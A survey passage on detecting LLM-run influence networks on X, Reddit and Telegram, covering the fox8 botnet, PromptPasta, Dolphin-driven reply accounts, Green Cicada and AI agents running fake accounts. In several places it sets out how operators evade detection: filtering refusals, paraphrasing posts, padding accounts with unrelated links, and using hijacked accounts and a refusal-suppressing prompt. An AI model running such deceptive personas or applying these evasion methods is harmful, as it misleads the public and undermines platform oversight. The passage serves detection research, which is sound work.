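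Louvain would separate the readers from the campaign in this example, because the ties between them total 120 and merging them would raise modularity only if that total exceeded about 457. It would not show which community was the campaign, so the investigator would have to look at the links and profiles, as Minici and colleagues did.

Ranking accounts by centrality can also combine unrelated campaigns in one list, or miss a small campaign because a larger one has stronger ties. One remedy is to find communities first and then calculate centrality within each. In the example, this would give the 20 campaign accounts equally high scores within their community. The investigator would still have to examine each community, but could start with its most central members.

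### Keeping each kind of evidence separate

The newest of these methods, published in 2026, returns to community detection. In *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues argue that campaigns are easy to hide in fused networks. If any kind of tie is enough to join two accounts, an operator can have each account repost or mention random strangers until the campaign blends in. They instead use a multiplex network, with separate layers for hashtags, retweets, mentions and links.

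Within each layer, the weight of the tie between accounts u and v is

w_uv = Σ_k Σ_Δt e^(−βΔt) / (n_k − 1).

For links, k runs over the addresses that both accounts posted, and n_k is the number of accounts that posted address k. Δt is the time from one account's post to the other's next post of the same address, and β sets how quickly the weight falls as Δt grows. With β at 0.1 per minute, a gap of ten minutes reduces the weight to 37% and a gap of an hour to about 0.2%. Because there is no fixed time window, a boundary can't separate posts made a few seconds apart.

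Dividing by n_k − 1 also corrects the weakness of cosine similarity for accounts that share only one popular link. A match on a link shared by 500 accounts adds at most 1/499 to a tie, compared with 1/9 for a link shared by ten.

For each layer, Iannucci and colleagues choose the β that gives the highest modularity. This doesn't require labels, but a larger β weakens most ties, which can raise modularity even without a campaign. They then run the Leiden algorithm on all four layers together to find groups that are closely connected across several kinds of activity.

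The method was tested on the 26 labelled campaigns by taking, for each one, the community that best matched the labelled accounts. In 21 cases, at least 95% of that community's members belonged to the campaign. However, the best-matching community contained a median of only 11% of the campaign's accounts. Combining layers can split a group that is clear in one of them. An investigator without labels also wouldn't know which community to examine, and Iannucci and colleagues point out that modularity places organic accounts in communities too.

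Links alone did poorly. In the link layer, the best community never contained more than 12% of a campaign's accounts, and in 15 campaigns the share rounded to zero. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* reported strong co-URL results, but it ranked accounts instead of requiring them to end up in one community, and it ignored how far apart in time they had posted a link. The data may also have weakened the link layer's results, because Seckin and colleagues replaced every web address in the public dataset with a code to protect privacy, so users can't follow short links or group addresses by website.

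Iannucci and colleagues also tested a method that flags accounts for posting nearly identical text close together in time. In the median campaign, it flagged just over two thirds of the campaign's accounts, but only about 10% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign. The method was this imprecise even before operators had LLMs to reword their posts, because many organic accounts repeated one another closely enough to look suspicious.

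## The fox8 botnet: ChatGPT accounts that linked to three websites

By April 2023, some Twitter accounts were accidentally posting ChatGPT's refusals because their operators didn't check its output. At the time, ChatGPT often answered requests that broke OpenAI's rules with an apology containing the words "as an AI language model". Willison (2023), in *Latest Twitter search results for "as an AI language model"*, noted that searching for the phrase turned up hundreds of accounts driven by GPT models. Vice's *AI Spam Is Already Flooding the Internet* describes a spam network of at least 59,645 accounts and connects it to a similar refusal.

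*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes fox8, a network of 1,140 LLM-run accounts that promoted cryptocurrency news sites. It was the first LLM-run network that researchers documented in detail.

### A phrase and three websites

Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase in tweets posted between October 1, 2022 and April 23, 2023, and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. They checked a sample of 100 accounts by hand and found that 76 probably belonged to people who were posting or reposting ChatGPT's answers.

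During these checks, they noticed that some of the suspected bots kept linking to the same three websites: fox8.news (unrelated to fox8.com, a real news outlet), cryptnomics.org and globaleconomics.news. The sites looked like news publishers, but they named no editors and took all their articles from outlets such as Vox and Forbes. Pop-ups urged visitors to install suspicious software. The registration records hid the owner's identity, but a single operator probably owned all three sites, because the domains were registered within a day of each other (two on February 8, 2023 and the third the next day), had the same IP address and apparently used the same design template.

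Yang and Menczer then selected every account that had linked to any of the three sites, which gave 1,140 accounts. They appear to have looked only among the 9,112 accounts from the phrase search. They later compared fox8 with the other accounts from that search, which numbered 7,972, exactly 1,140 fewer. Every known fox8 account had therefore both posted the phrase and linked to at least one of the sites.

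### How the accounts behaved

Individually, the accounts looked like real people's. Many posted selfies, which the operator had copied from Instagram and other websites. Most were more than seven years old, although the websites they linked to were only weeks old. The spam network Vice reported on also consisted mostly of old accounts. Some had unrelated early tweets followed by a gap of several years, which suggests that someone had hijacked or bought them. Yang and Menczer don't establish how fox8's operator got its accounts.

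The follower network looked much less natural. On average, each account followed about 13 others in the group and had about 14 followers there. Among ordinary users, a few people have many followers and most have few, but the fox8 accounts all had similar numbers (the standard deviation was about five). *Kai-Cheng Yang* (2023), a report in My heart's in Accra on a talk by Yang, notes the missing "long tail" of little-followed accounts as a sign that someone arranged the follows. The accounts also replied to each other more than chance or shared interests would explain. The probability that one fox8 account had replied to another was 0.2%, compared with 0.016% among the 7,972 other accounts that had posted the phrase.

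On average, 26% of a fox8 account's posts were original tweets, 36% were replies and 38% were retweets or quotes. These shares varied between accounts, with standard deviations of 21 to 22 percentage points, but they varied much more among human accounts. Most of the popular hashtags were about cryptocurrency.

The accounts' recent tweets included 1,205 with wording that revealed ChatGPT had written them. In 81% of these, ChatGPT was refusing to write something harmful, hateful or negative. Another 12% were responses to requests it couldn't carry out, such as browsing Twitter. These proportions don't show what the operator usually asked for, because harmful requests are the most likely to produce a refusal. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 149,783 tweets by fox8 accounts in the public dataset, so fewer than one in 100 revealed the use of ChatGPT. Yang and Menczer couldn't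 confirm that ChatGPT wrote all the others.

### Bot detectors and AI-text detectors

Botometer, a machine-learning tool, scored Twitter accounts from 0 (human-like) to 5 (bot-like). With a threshold of 2.5, it detected almost none of the fox8 accounts. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT came out.

AI-text detectors did little better. GPTZero, a commercial tool, gave near-zero probabilities of AI authorship even to the tweets in which ChatGPT identified itself. OpenAI's detector gave those tweets very high scores on its scale of 0 to 100, but its scores for the accounts' other tweets covered the whole range.

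Averaging the OpenAI scores for each account worked better. The fox8 accounts averaged 57.7, and a comparison group of 1,140 human accounts averaged 48.6. The best cut-off, 52.7, gave an F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines precision and recall, and flagging every account in this evenly split sample would have scored 0.67.

The same cut-off failed on ordinary Twitter accounts, flagging 815 of the 1,986 that Yang and Menczer had picked at random. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the errors came from very short tweets, such as "thank you" and "amen", which each scored above 60. OpenAI later withdrew the detector.

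Newer tools do much better on the fox8 data. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, had two language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, then trained detectors to tell the imitations from the originals. They tested one of these detectors, based on a small language model called mBERT, and several existing tools on fox8 without any further training. The ROC-AUC scores were:

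| Detector | Single tweets | Whole accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Binoculars | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| OSM-Det | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| New detector (mBERT) | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Accounts are easier to classify than single tweets because averaging many weak signals cancels some errors. With 20 tweets per account, the new detector already scored about 0.97.

However, a high score on this dataset doesn't prove that a detector recognizes AI writing. In *POLAR*, Bento, Buzelin and colleagues (2026) measured whether each account's language was closer to words about scams and finance or to words about daily life. That measure alone had a ROC-AUC of 0.96, so the bots' subject matter nearly identifies them. Wang and colleagues' detector was 98.46% accurate using profiles, behaviour and tweets, and just as accurate using profiles alone. The human accounts also came from datasets collected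 years earlier, so a detector could be picking up differences between the two periods. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that more advanced bots could be much harder to detect than fox8.

### What Louvain and Infomap would probably have found

Yang and Menczer suggest that shared domains could identify the bots, but they didn't run Louvain or Infomap, so we can only infer what either algorithm would have found.

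If every fox8 account linked to the same site, a co-domain network would contain 1,140 × 1,139 / 2 = 649,230 ties among them. This is an upper limit, because Yang and Menczer accepted accounts that had linked to any of the three sites. At the other extreme, if each account linked to only one site, with 380 accounts per site, the network would contain three separate groups with 216,030 ties in total. Louvain and Infomap would almost certainly both find groups this large and dense. The groups are also far above the size at which the resolution limit usually causes trouble. A simple search for connected components might have been enough to find them.

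An investigator would still have to prepare the network carefully. Only about 3% of a fox8 account's tweets linked to the three sites, which is roughly four links among the 131 or so tweets per account in the dataset. Ties from popular sites such as YouTube would outweigh these unless the investigator removed those sites, as Yi did, or used TF-IDF weights. In a collection of a million accounts, a site shared by 1,140 of them has an idf of about 6.8, so even four links to it would count heavily.

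Matching accounts by exact article address instead of by website would have produced a much sparser network. If the operator's sites had 1,000 articles and each account linked to four at random, an account would share an article with only about 18 others, but could share a website with as many as 1,139.

Some filters designed for other campaigns would have worked badly here. For example, Silva and colleagues required each account to have at least ten distinct items. Applied to websites, that rule would have excluded any bot that linked to fewer than ten.

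The public data, the Observatory on Social Media's *Fox8-23 AI-powered social bot dataset* (2023), covers 2,280 accounts. Half of them are bots, so the operator's sites are not rare in it. A site that all the bots shared would have an idf of only 0.69, the same as the national newspaper in the earlier example. Keeping the strongest 0.5% of ties would also leave at most 12,990, equal to 2% of the possible ties among the bots. A realistic test of the algorithms would require adding many more organic accounts.

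Wang and colleagues tried an unsupervised network method called UnDBot on the fox8 data. It labelled nearly every account a bot, with a recall of 0.998 but a precision of only 0.51 in the balanced sample. UnDBot is neither Louvain nor Infomap, and Wang and colleagues don't describe it as using shared links, so its failure is only weak evidence of how a co-domain network would perform.

The evidence that ChatGPT was involved came from refusal messages that the accounts posted by accident. Even a perfect grouping of the accounts by shared links would not have revealed this, because a link network contains no information about how posts were written.

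### Accounts that the search could not find

These 1,140 accounts can't be used to test the recall of a co-domain network, because Yang and Menczer selected them for linking to the three sites. Recall would look nearly perfect, but that wouldn't show how many of the operator's other accounts never linked to those sites. Precision is less of a problem because the researchers also checked the accounts by hand, though they say even experts can't easily judge such accounts individually.

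The phrase search also missed any bot that linked to the sites but never posted a refusal. Searching all of Twitter for the three domains could have found those accounts, and there may have been many. The average fox8 account had 74 followers, of which only about 14 were among the 1,140. The other 60 could have been ordinary users, unrelated spam accounts or more of the operator's bots.

The number of giveaway tweets also suggests that the network was larger. The 1,140 accounts had posted 1,205 of them, barely more than one each. If all the operator's accounts were equally likely to post one, and each such tweet was independent of the others, so few repeats would imply a network of roughly 10,000 accounts, most of which never posted one. This estimate is fragile because the count covers only each account's 200 most recent tweets. If 140 of the accounts had no giveaway tweet among those, the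 estimate would fall to about 3,000.

To measure how many fox8 accounts the link search missed, an investigator would need to find fox8 accounts without relying on links. One option is to look for other accounts that followed, and were followed by, many of the known bots, then check how many had linked to the three sites. Yang and Menczer collected the necessary follower lists but analysed only the follows among the known bots.

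### Why fox8 was easy to find

Fox8's operator probably owned the websites it promoted. Ordinary users had little reason to link to new sites that copied articles from Vox and Forbes, so the links distinguished the accounts, much as links to mock news sites did in the 2024 election influence campaign that Minici and colleagues found. The websites' common IP address and registration dates were also evidence of shared control, independent of the accounts' behaviour.

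The operator also had all the accounts promote the same few sites. If each group of ten accounts had promoted its own site, the 114 sites would have created only 5,130 ties, and either algorithm would probably have returned 114 small groups. Investigators would then have needed the registration records or the follower network to connect the groups.

The operators' most avoidable mistake was posting ChatGPT's refusals, which a simple keyword filter could have caught. In Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026), a later account of the discovery, the researchers call the coders "a bit sloppy" and describe fox8 as "only the tip of the iceberg". More careful operators can filter their posts or use open models that never refuse.

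A text filter would not have hidden the links, though, because the operator still had to post the sites' addresses. Operators who only want to spread an opinion don't need a website, and some later LLM-run campaigns didn't use one.

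## A pro-Trump AI network on X: where clustering by content fails

Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes a network of at least 400 X accounts that used LLMs to write political replies, most of them supporting Donald Trump's second administration. The posts contained no links to outside websites. A co-URL network would therefore have no ties between the accounts, so Louvain and Infomap could not group them.

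Content-based clustering instead groups accounts by how similar their text is. It did fairly well on Twitter's archive of campaigns from before LLMs.

### From identical posts to similar meanings

The simplest method is to look for identical posts. A program puts each post into lower case, removes punctuation and extra spaces, and converts the result into a hash, a short code that is the same whenever the text is the same. This catches operators who copy and paste, as many did before LLMs. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, a study of campaigns that posed as grassroots movements, argues that hired posters have little commitment to the cause, so many spend little time making their accounts behave differently from one another.

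An investigator can find posts that partly match by measuring word overlap. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two posts share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. The same calculation can use trigrams, or runs of three consecutive words, to take word order into account.

A third method compares the meanings of posts, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. A language model called a sentence encoder produces the embeddings. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) uses an encoder that represents each message as 384 numbers and handles both English and Russian.

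The table compares five invented posts with the sentence "The town library opens a new reading room on Saturday." The overlap figures are exact, but the last column gives the expected result from a good encoder.

| Post | Same hash? | Word overlap | Trigram overlap | Similar embedding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THE TOWN LIBRARY opens a new reading room on Saturday!! | Yes | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The town library opens a new reading space this Saturday. | No | 0.67 | 0.45 | Yes |
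| From this weekend, readers can use an extra study area at the local library. | No | 0.09 | 0 | Probably |
| La biblioteca municipal abre una nueva sala de lectura el sábado. | No | 0 | 0 | If the encoder is multilingual |
| The town library wastes money on a new reading room. | No | 0.67 | 0.23 | Probably |

Hashing finds only the copy. Word overlap also finds the light rewording, but it misses the full paraphrase and the Spanish translation. Embeddings should find all four. The last post comes from someone who opposes the reading room, but it has as much word overlap with the original as the light rewording does, and an encoder would probably place it close to the original because both are about the same room.

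### From similar posts to groups of accounts

After computing the similarity between every pair of posts, the investigator can connect the pairs above a cut-off and extract groups with connected components or Louvain. Another option is k-means, which sorts posts into a preset number of clusters. It assigns each post to the nearest cluster centre, recalculates the centres, and repeats both steps until the centres stop moving.

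Either way, the investigator gets groups of posts and still has to turn them into groups of accounts. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* connected two accounts if a single tweet from each was similar enough. The more accounts post, the more likely this rule is to connect unrelated ones. The PromptPasta network averaged 390 posts a day over 90 days, or about 88 posts per account in total. Two accounts with 88 posts each have 7,744 pairs of posts to compare. If one unrelated pair of posts in 10,000 passes the similarity cut-off by chance, and the pairs are independent, the rule would connect about 54% of pairs of unrelated accounts with this many posts.

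Averaging the embeddings of each account's posts avoids this problem, but an account that writes about vaccines, tariffs and the White House press secretary gets an average that resembles none of its posts.

### What the operator varied and what stayed the same

Copypasta is internet slang for a block of text that people paste over and over. Alethea coined "PromptPasta" for the LLM version, in which one prompt produces many posts with the same message in slightly different words. Replies about Karoline Leavitt, the press secretary, repeatedly praised her in similar terms, often using "honest" and "transparent" together. An encoder would probably group these replies together, along with those of real people who admire Leavitt for the same reasons.

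Alethea also lists identical replies among its indicators, so exact matching would have caught some of the accounts. But the firm says the varied wording made it harder to trace the wider network. Its own software, Artemis, detected coordination mainly from the accounts' attributes and posting behaviour:

- Most of the accounts were created in batches on the same dates, and no news event explained the surges.
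- Many profile pictures came from other people's accounts or stock photo sites, and a few appeared on more than one profile.
- The accounts posted replies to people outside the network, typically 5 to 15 minutes after the original post and sometimes within a minute.
- They were active from about 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Eastern time, mostly between 9 and 6, and posted very little on weekends.
- Some posts contained errors that a human editor would probably have noticed, such as the hashtag #Trump2021 or a hashtag run together with a broken image link.

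Many real people reply to political posts during office hours, and some use stock photos. The batch creation dates are harder to explain innocently, especially combined with the other signs. An investigator could check how often randomly chosen accounts in the same conversations share creation dates.

The evidence that the network used a particular model is weaker. At least one account posted what looked like an LLM's error message. Alethea tried several chatbots and got the same wording from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, though not every time. The firm also asked Gemini about the message, and Gemini attributed it to a Google model, but this adds little because chatbots can't reliably identify where a text came from. Alethea concludes only that Gemini may have written some of the posts. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) similarly uses leaked prompt instructions, along with repeated text, to study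 how another AI-driven campaign generated its material.

Alethea has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells Artemis, and its report ends with an invitation to request a demonstration. The report links to about 20 example posts but doesn't list all 400 accounts or estimate how many organic accounts the software flagged by mistake. X suspended at least 70 of the accounts during the investigation, which offers some outside support. Alethea did not identify the operator or find a link to a foreign government.

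### The accounts take both sides on the Epstein files

In May and June 2025, about 140 of the accounts posted about the US government's files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. At first they broadly agreed, calling for the files' release and praising Trump, Attorney General Pam Bondi and FBI Director Kash Patel for promising it. On July 7, the Justice Department announced that it would not release a "client list". After a pause in activity, some of the accounts defended the decision while others attacked Bondi and Trump. At least one account that had praised Bondi in May criticized her in July.

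The network split on more than one subject. In late January, about 20% of its posts mentioned Rachel Maddow, a liberal television host. Some accounts praised her reporting, others condemned it, and one did both at different times. Another part of the network kept praising Leavitt after the dispute over the files began.

Alethea thinks the models were following trends in news and social media instead of a fixed script. In a later promotional post about *Rolling Stone*'s coverage, Alethea adds that many of the bots drew on different partisan sources and ended up arguing with one another. The original report doesn't document such arguments and describes the network's posts as replies to people outside the network.

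A simpler explanation may be that the prompt asked for a supportive reply to whatever post the account was answering, which would lead the model to agree with both Bondi's defenders and her critics. The operator could also have changed the instructions for some accounts. Without the prompts, outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

Whatever the cause, accounts in both camps still shared batch creation dates, lacked original images and occasionally reposted pro-Trump influencers. An investigator who grouped accounts by opinion in July would have split one operator's accounts into two opposing groups, each mixed with real people who held the same view.

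### Why a better cut-off doesn't solve the problem

Content-based clustering can fail on a network like this in three distinct ways.

Rewording hides related accounts because a paraphrase can keep the message while removing nearly all the word overlap, as in the library example. Embeddings help, but an LLM can also change the tone, length or supporting argument until two posts from the same prompt are no more similar than two posts from unrelated accounts.

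Clustering by content can group unrelated people who write about the same topic. Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured the average similarity of messages within each source. The Reddit military affairs community r/CredibleDefense scored at least 0.51, while six Telegram channels covering the wars in Ukraine and Gaza scored between 0.32 and 0.46. The Reddit users' messages were similar because they wrote about a narrow subject in specialist vocabulary, not because they were coordinating.

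Clustering by content splits a campaign when its accounts post conflicting opinions. If the 140 accounts had divided evenly over the Epstein files, no cluster based on opinion could have contained more than 70 of them, and 4,900 of the 9,730 possible pairs would have had one account on each side.

Changing the cut-off reduces one of these errors but increases the other. A looser cut-off might reunite the two camps because both wrote about the Epstein files, but it would also bring in everyone else who did. If 100,000 organic accounts had joined that conversation, the campaign would make up 0.14% of the cluster. A stricter cut-off removes many of those accounts but splits the campaign into smaller clusters.

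Extending the period can sometimes help. The accounts mostly agreed in May and June, so clustering those months' posts could have grouped them before they diverged. The investigator would still need other evidence to distinguish the AI accounts from the many real Trump supporters who wanted the files released and later disagreed about the decision.

### Adding up weak signs of AI writing

One response is to test whether an AI wrote the posts instead of whether they resemble each other. Grimme (2026) uses both tests in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*. Grimme generated messages with GPT, planted them in streams of real posts, and compared several detectors that classify one message at a time. The best was based on RoBERTa, a language model often used for classifying text. Grimme then combined its results by user, time and topic, and recovered clear patterns from the planted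 campaigns.

As with the fox8 accounts, even a mediocre detector becomes useful when it has many posts per account. Suppose a detector flags 70% of AI-written posts and 20% of human ones, and that there are 400 LLM-run accounts and 100,000 organic accounts, with 20 posts each.

| | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single posts | 5,600 | 400,000 | 1.4% |
| Accounts with at least 10 flagged posts | 393 | about 260 | 60% |

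This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, but they aren't, because someone whose style looks artificial will be flagged repeatedly. When Yang and Menczer tried averaging on ordinary Twitter accounts, it failed partly because very short tweets misled the detector.

Grouping posts by time and topic can reveal a campaign even when each account posts too little to judge. With the same detector, 1,000 human posts on a topic would produce about 200 flags, give or take 13. Adding 100 AI-written posts would raise the total to about 270, or 50 more than if people had written all 1,100. That excess is nearly four times the usual random variation. Adding only ten AI-written posts would produce about five extra flags, too few to notice. An operator who spreads a small number of posts over many topics could therefore stay hidden.

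This approach has an advantage for a network like PromptPasta because it works even when the accounts disagree, so it could flag both Bondi's defenders and her critics. However, accounts that use AI aren't necessarily part of an influence campaign, as the gambling networks on Facebook showed. Grimme also analysed posts from the 2024 US presidential election, again by user, time and topic, and found a growing volume of AI-written material along with signs of coordination. The planted campaigns are a stronger test than the election posts because the researcher knew which messages were artificial.

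### Scoring a whole narrative

Antonakaki and Ioannidis don't try to identify AI-written posts. They look for signs that a source's output as a whole is coordinated, and combine four measurements:

- **Similarity of meaning (H):** the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of up to 800 of the source's messages.
- **Burstiness (B):** (σ − μ)/(σ + μ), where μ is the average time between posts and σ its standard deviation. It runs from −1 for perfectly regular posting to nearly 1 for sharp bursts.
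- **Repeated phrases (R):** the average Jaccard similarity between the source's 100 most common trigrams and those of each other source.
- **Variety of vocabulary (D):** the average share of distinct words in a sliding window of 500 words.

They rescale each measurement so that the lowest source in the comparison gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The synthetic narrative coordination score is then

SNC = 0.25 (H + B + R − D).

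It can range from −0.25 to 0.75. Antonakaki and Ioannidis calculated it for six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities, using about 353,000 posts and comments on six geopolitical subjects from 2023 to 2026.

In the data on the war in Ukraine, the pro-Russian channel IntelSlava ranked first with 0.450, followed by DDGeopolitics with 0.416. Rybar, another pro-Russian channel, had the most similar messages of any Telegram channel but ranked last among those channels with 0.043. Antonakaki and Ioannidis take this as evidence that no single measurement is enough.

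Rybar's low score also shows a weakness in the combined score. Rybar posts in Russian, so it shares almost no trigrams with English-language channels, and Russian word endings make its vocabulary look more varied. Both effects lower its score whether or not it coordinates with anyone. An operator who published the same message in several languages would also score lower and so be harder to detect.

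Burstiness can also produce false positives. Some Reddit communities had scores as high as about 0.76 because breaking news set off bursts of comments. Because the scores are rescaled relative to one another, some source always ranks first, even if none is coordinated.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis had no labels showing which sources were coordinated, so they couldn't measure precision or recall. They also gave all four measurements equal weight without testing other weights. The score is better suited to choosing which channels to examine than to finding accounts like those in the PromptPasta network. An account with 88 short replies may repeat few phrases often enough to compare.

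### Identifying accounts by what they do

Accounts can also be analysed by their behaviour, without using their text. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) analysed 38 million actions by 12,064 Reddit users between 2015 and 2018. Reddit had linked 99 of these accounts to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that ran influence campaigns.

The researchers treated each account's history as a series of decisions. They recorded what had recently happened to the account, such as whether anyone had engaged with its posts, and what it did next, such as starting a thread or replying to a comment. From this they estimated how likely the account was to take each action in each situation, which they called its policy. They trained one classifier to distinguish the policies of Russian accounts from those of organic users and, for comparison, another on embeddings of the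 same accounts' text.

They report macro-F1, which calculates an F1 score for each of the two groups and averages them:

| Data available | Behaviour | Text |
|---|---|---|
| First three actions | 91.4% | 74.2% |
| Full history | 94.9% | 91.2% |

These averages understate how often the classifiers failed on the Russian accounts, because nearly all the users were organic and the F1 score for that group would be close to 100% even with dozens of mistakes. If the researchers scored all 12,064 users, then with the full history the F1 score for the Russian accounts alone was roughly 90% for behaviour and 83% for text. With three actions, it was roughly 83% for behaviour and 49% for text. Behaviour's advantage over text is therefore largest when an account is new and has written very little.

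The behavioural method also stayed accurate when the researchers replaced some actions with random ones. With 10% of actions replaced, the macro-F1 of the simplest version fell only from 94.4% to 93.4%. But an operator trying to evade detection could copy the habits of real users rather than act at random, and 18 of the 99 Russian accounts already behaved much more like organic users than the rest did.

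These results come from a single campaign that predates modern LLMs, and the classifier needed labelled accounts to learn from. The Russian accounts mostly started threads or commented directly on other people's threads, and rarely replied to comments. The PromptPasta accounts posted almost only replies, so a classifier trained on the Russian accounts could easily mistake them for ordinary users.

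## AI campaigns that post few links or link to real news

A co-URL network could not connect the PromptPasta accounts, and the same has been true of other LLM-run campaigns. Some wrote replies instead of promoting a website, and one linked to real news stories. Investigators found these campaigns mostly through other evidence.

### Accounts that only reply

In *Digital Yard Signs* (2024), Clemson University researchers Linvill and Warren describe a network of at least 686 LLM-run accounts on X. They counted more than 130,000 posts, or about 190 per account. Every post was a reply to a real user, and the accounts never answered when someone replied to them. The accounts averaged about 24 followers, most of them apparently fake, but a typical reply still got several dozen views because it appeared under someone else's post.

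The accounts posed as American conservatives. They supported Donald Trump for president, attacked four Democratic candidates for the Senate, and took sides in two Republican primaries. Linvill and Warren think the operator may have been American, because a foreign government would have had little reason to pick these targets.

As with fox8, many of the accounts posted text that revealed an AI had written it. In May 2024, one account's reply to Senator Sherrod Brown began by saying that its writer was an AI language model trained by OpenAI. In June, the operator switched to Dolphin, an open model tuned to refuse fewer requests. Dolphin often added notes about how a post followed its instructions, and some of the notes mentioned saving kittens. This matches a prompt published by Dolphin's creator, which tells the model that a kitten will die each time it disobeys.

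According to NBC News' *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda*, the researchers connected the accounts through their metadata, what they wrote and whom they replied to. Some accounts repeatedly attacked the same people together. Neither the researchers nor NBC News describes any evidence based on links.

An investigator could build a similar network by connecting accounts that replied to the same people, rather than accounts that shared the same links. Popular targets would cause the same problem as popular links. In a collection of a million accounts, if 200,000 had replied to Trump, his idf would be only 1.6. A House candidate with 2,000 repliers would have an idf of 6.2. The network's roughly 2,800 posts about an Arizona House primary are therefore a better lead than its posts about the presidential election. Combinations of targets could be even more revealing,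 since few organic accounts have a reason to comment on an Ohio Senate primary, an Arizona House primary and a North Carolina voter ID law. Linvill and Warren don't say how many of the accounts commented on all three.

Grouping these accounts by their text would be harder. Each reply was about the subject of the post it answered, and many were about sports, which Linvill and Warren think was camouflage. Dolphin also generated a note that the reply did not repeat anything from the original post. If the model was always instructed to avoid such repetition, replies to the same person would have shared fewer words.

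### Rewording what real people post

In August 2024, the Australian security company CyberCX (2024) reported a network of at least 5,000 X accounts, which it named Green Cicada. It concluded that an LLM-based system almost certainly controlled them. The system appeared to reword divisive posts by real users and publish the results as new posts and replies. CyberCX inferred this partly from malformed outputs and judged that the operator was still developing or testing the system.

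This tactic can make content-based clustering group the wrong accounts. A paraphrase is usually closest in meaning to the post it came from, so comparing posts with an encoder would tend to connect each influence account to the organic user it copied, and might not connect two influence accounts that copied different users. A co-URL network would have the same problem if the paraphrases kept the links from the original posts.

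Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) report in *A New Brood* that the network has returned. The new accounts claimed to be from Australia, the United States or the Philippines and posted AI-generated commentary on each country's politics and culture. The researchers think the network very likely originates in China and uses an LLM, based on the coordination of its messages and the structure of the text. Content was therefore useful here, but structure is a different clue from similarity of meaning, since two posts on unrelated subjects can have the same structure.

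*X’s pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* (2026), a weekly digest from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, puts the network at 130 accounts and reports that X suspended it. Each figure covers only the accounts that investigators found, so the fall from 5,000 to 130 doesn't prove that the operation shrank. The Australian group consisted of 27 hijacked accounts. These keep their original creation dates, so a search for batches of new accounts would miss them.

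### Real news stories in a covert campaign

The campaign that OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon" linked to real journalism. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Their users generated short comments and images blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. X accounts that were probably inauthentic then posted this material "alongside links to legitimate news stories" about data centers' power demand and a grid operator's capacity auctions, which set the price of guaranteed future power supply.

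OpenAI thinks the users belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. OpenAI's evidence came from what the users typed and uploaded to ChatGPT and from finding the model's output on X, not from a link network.

Links to real news put a campaign in the same community as ordinary readers. Suppose 20 campaign accounts and 380 organic ones share the same story. This creates 79,800 ties, of which only 190 join two campaign accounts. If Louvain or Infomap groups all the sharers together, the community has perfect recall but only 5% precision. The national newspaper in the TF-IDF example causes the same problem, except that here even the exact address matches.

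The other links that accounts post may separate the campaign from the readers. Suppose each reader has also posted nine links that nobody else in the group posted, all with equal weight, while the campaign accounts have posted only the story. Two campaign accounts have a similarity of 1, a campaign account and a reader have 0.32, and two readers have 0.1. Removing ties below 0.5 would leave the campaign accounts connected only to each other.

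An operator can prevent this by having each account post other things. The users asked ChatGPT to help with work reports, one of which recommended building believable Facebook personas with lifestyle, current affairs and professional content. It also recommended keeping backup accounts and separating the accounts' activity to keep the platform from detecting coordination. If each campaign account in the example posted nine unrelated links of its own, its similarity to its partners would also be 0.1, and the cut-off would no longer help.

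Matching exact addresses would probably work better here than matching websites, unlike with fox8, because few people may share any one article about capacity auctions. If the campaign accounts all posted the same three or four articles, they might stand out, but so might journalists and activists who follow the subject. OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts posted the links or how many other people shared the same stories, so we can't tell whether this would have worked. The accounts also used the hashtag #capacityauction, which may have been rarer than the links.

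OpenAI's report also covers a second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", in which the company looked beyond its own records. A group of X accounts had falsely claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. None appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, but they repeatedly promoted accounts that had. Once, accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it looked inauthentic, dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. Because no apparently genuine account quoted the post, it was as useful for connecting the accounts as a link to an obscure website.

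### AI agents that open and run the accounts

In September 2026, the *New York Times* reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used AI agents to run thousands of fake accounts (summarized in the Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, 2026). Agents are models that can operate software and carry out tasks with little supervision. They opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false information about politics and current events. US officials said this was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign.

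The investigation attributed the Israeli campaigns to two private firms. One was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. It reportedly ran about 1,000 accounts with DeepSeek, a Chinese open model, and published content both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the elections. IntelEye denies running influence campaigns and says it was doing defensive research. Its co-founder said that the company bought 10,000 accounts but only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents commented on posts to boost engagement, without much success.

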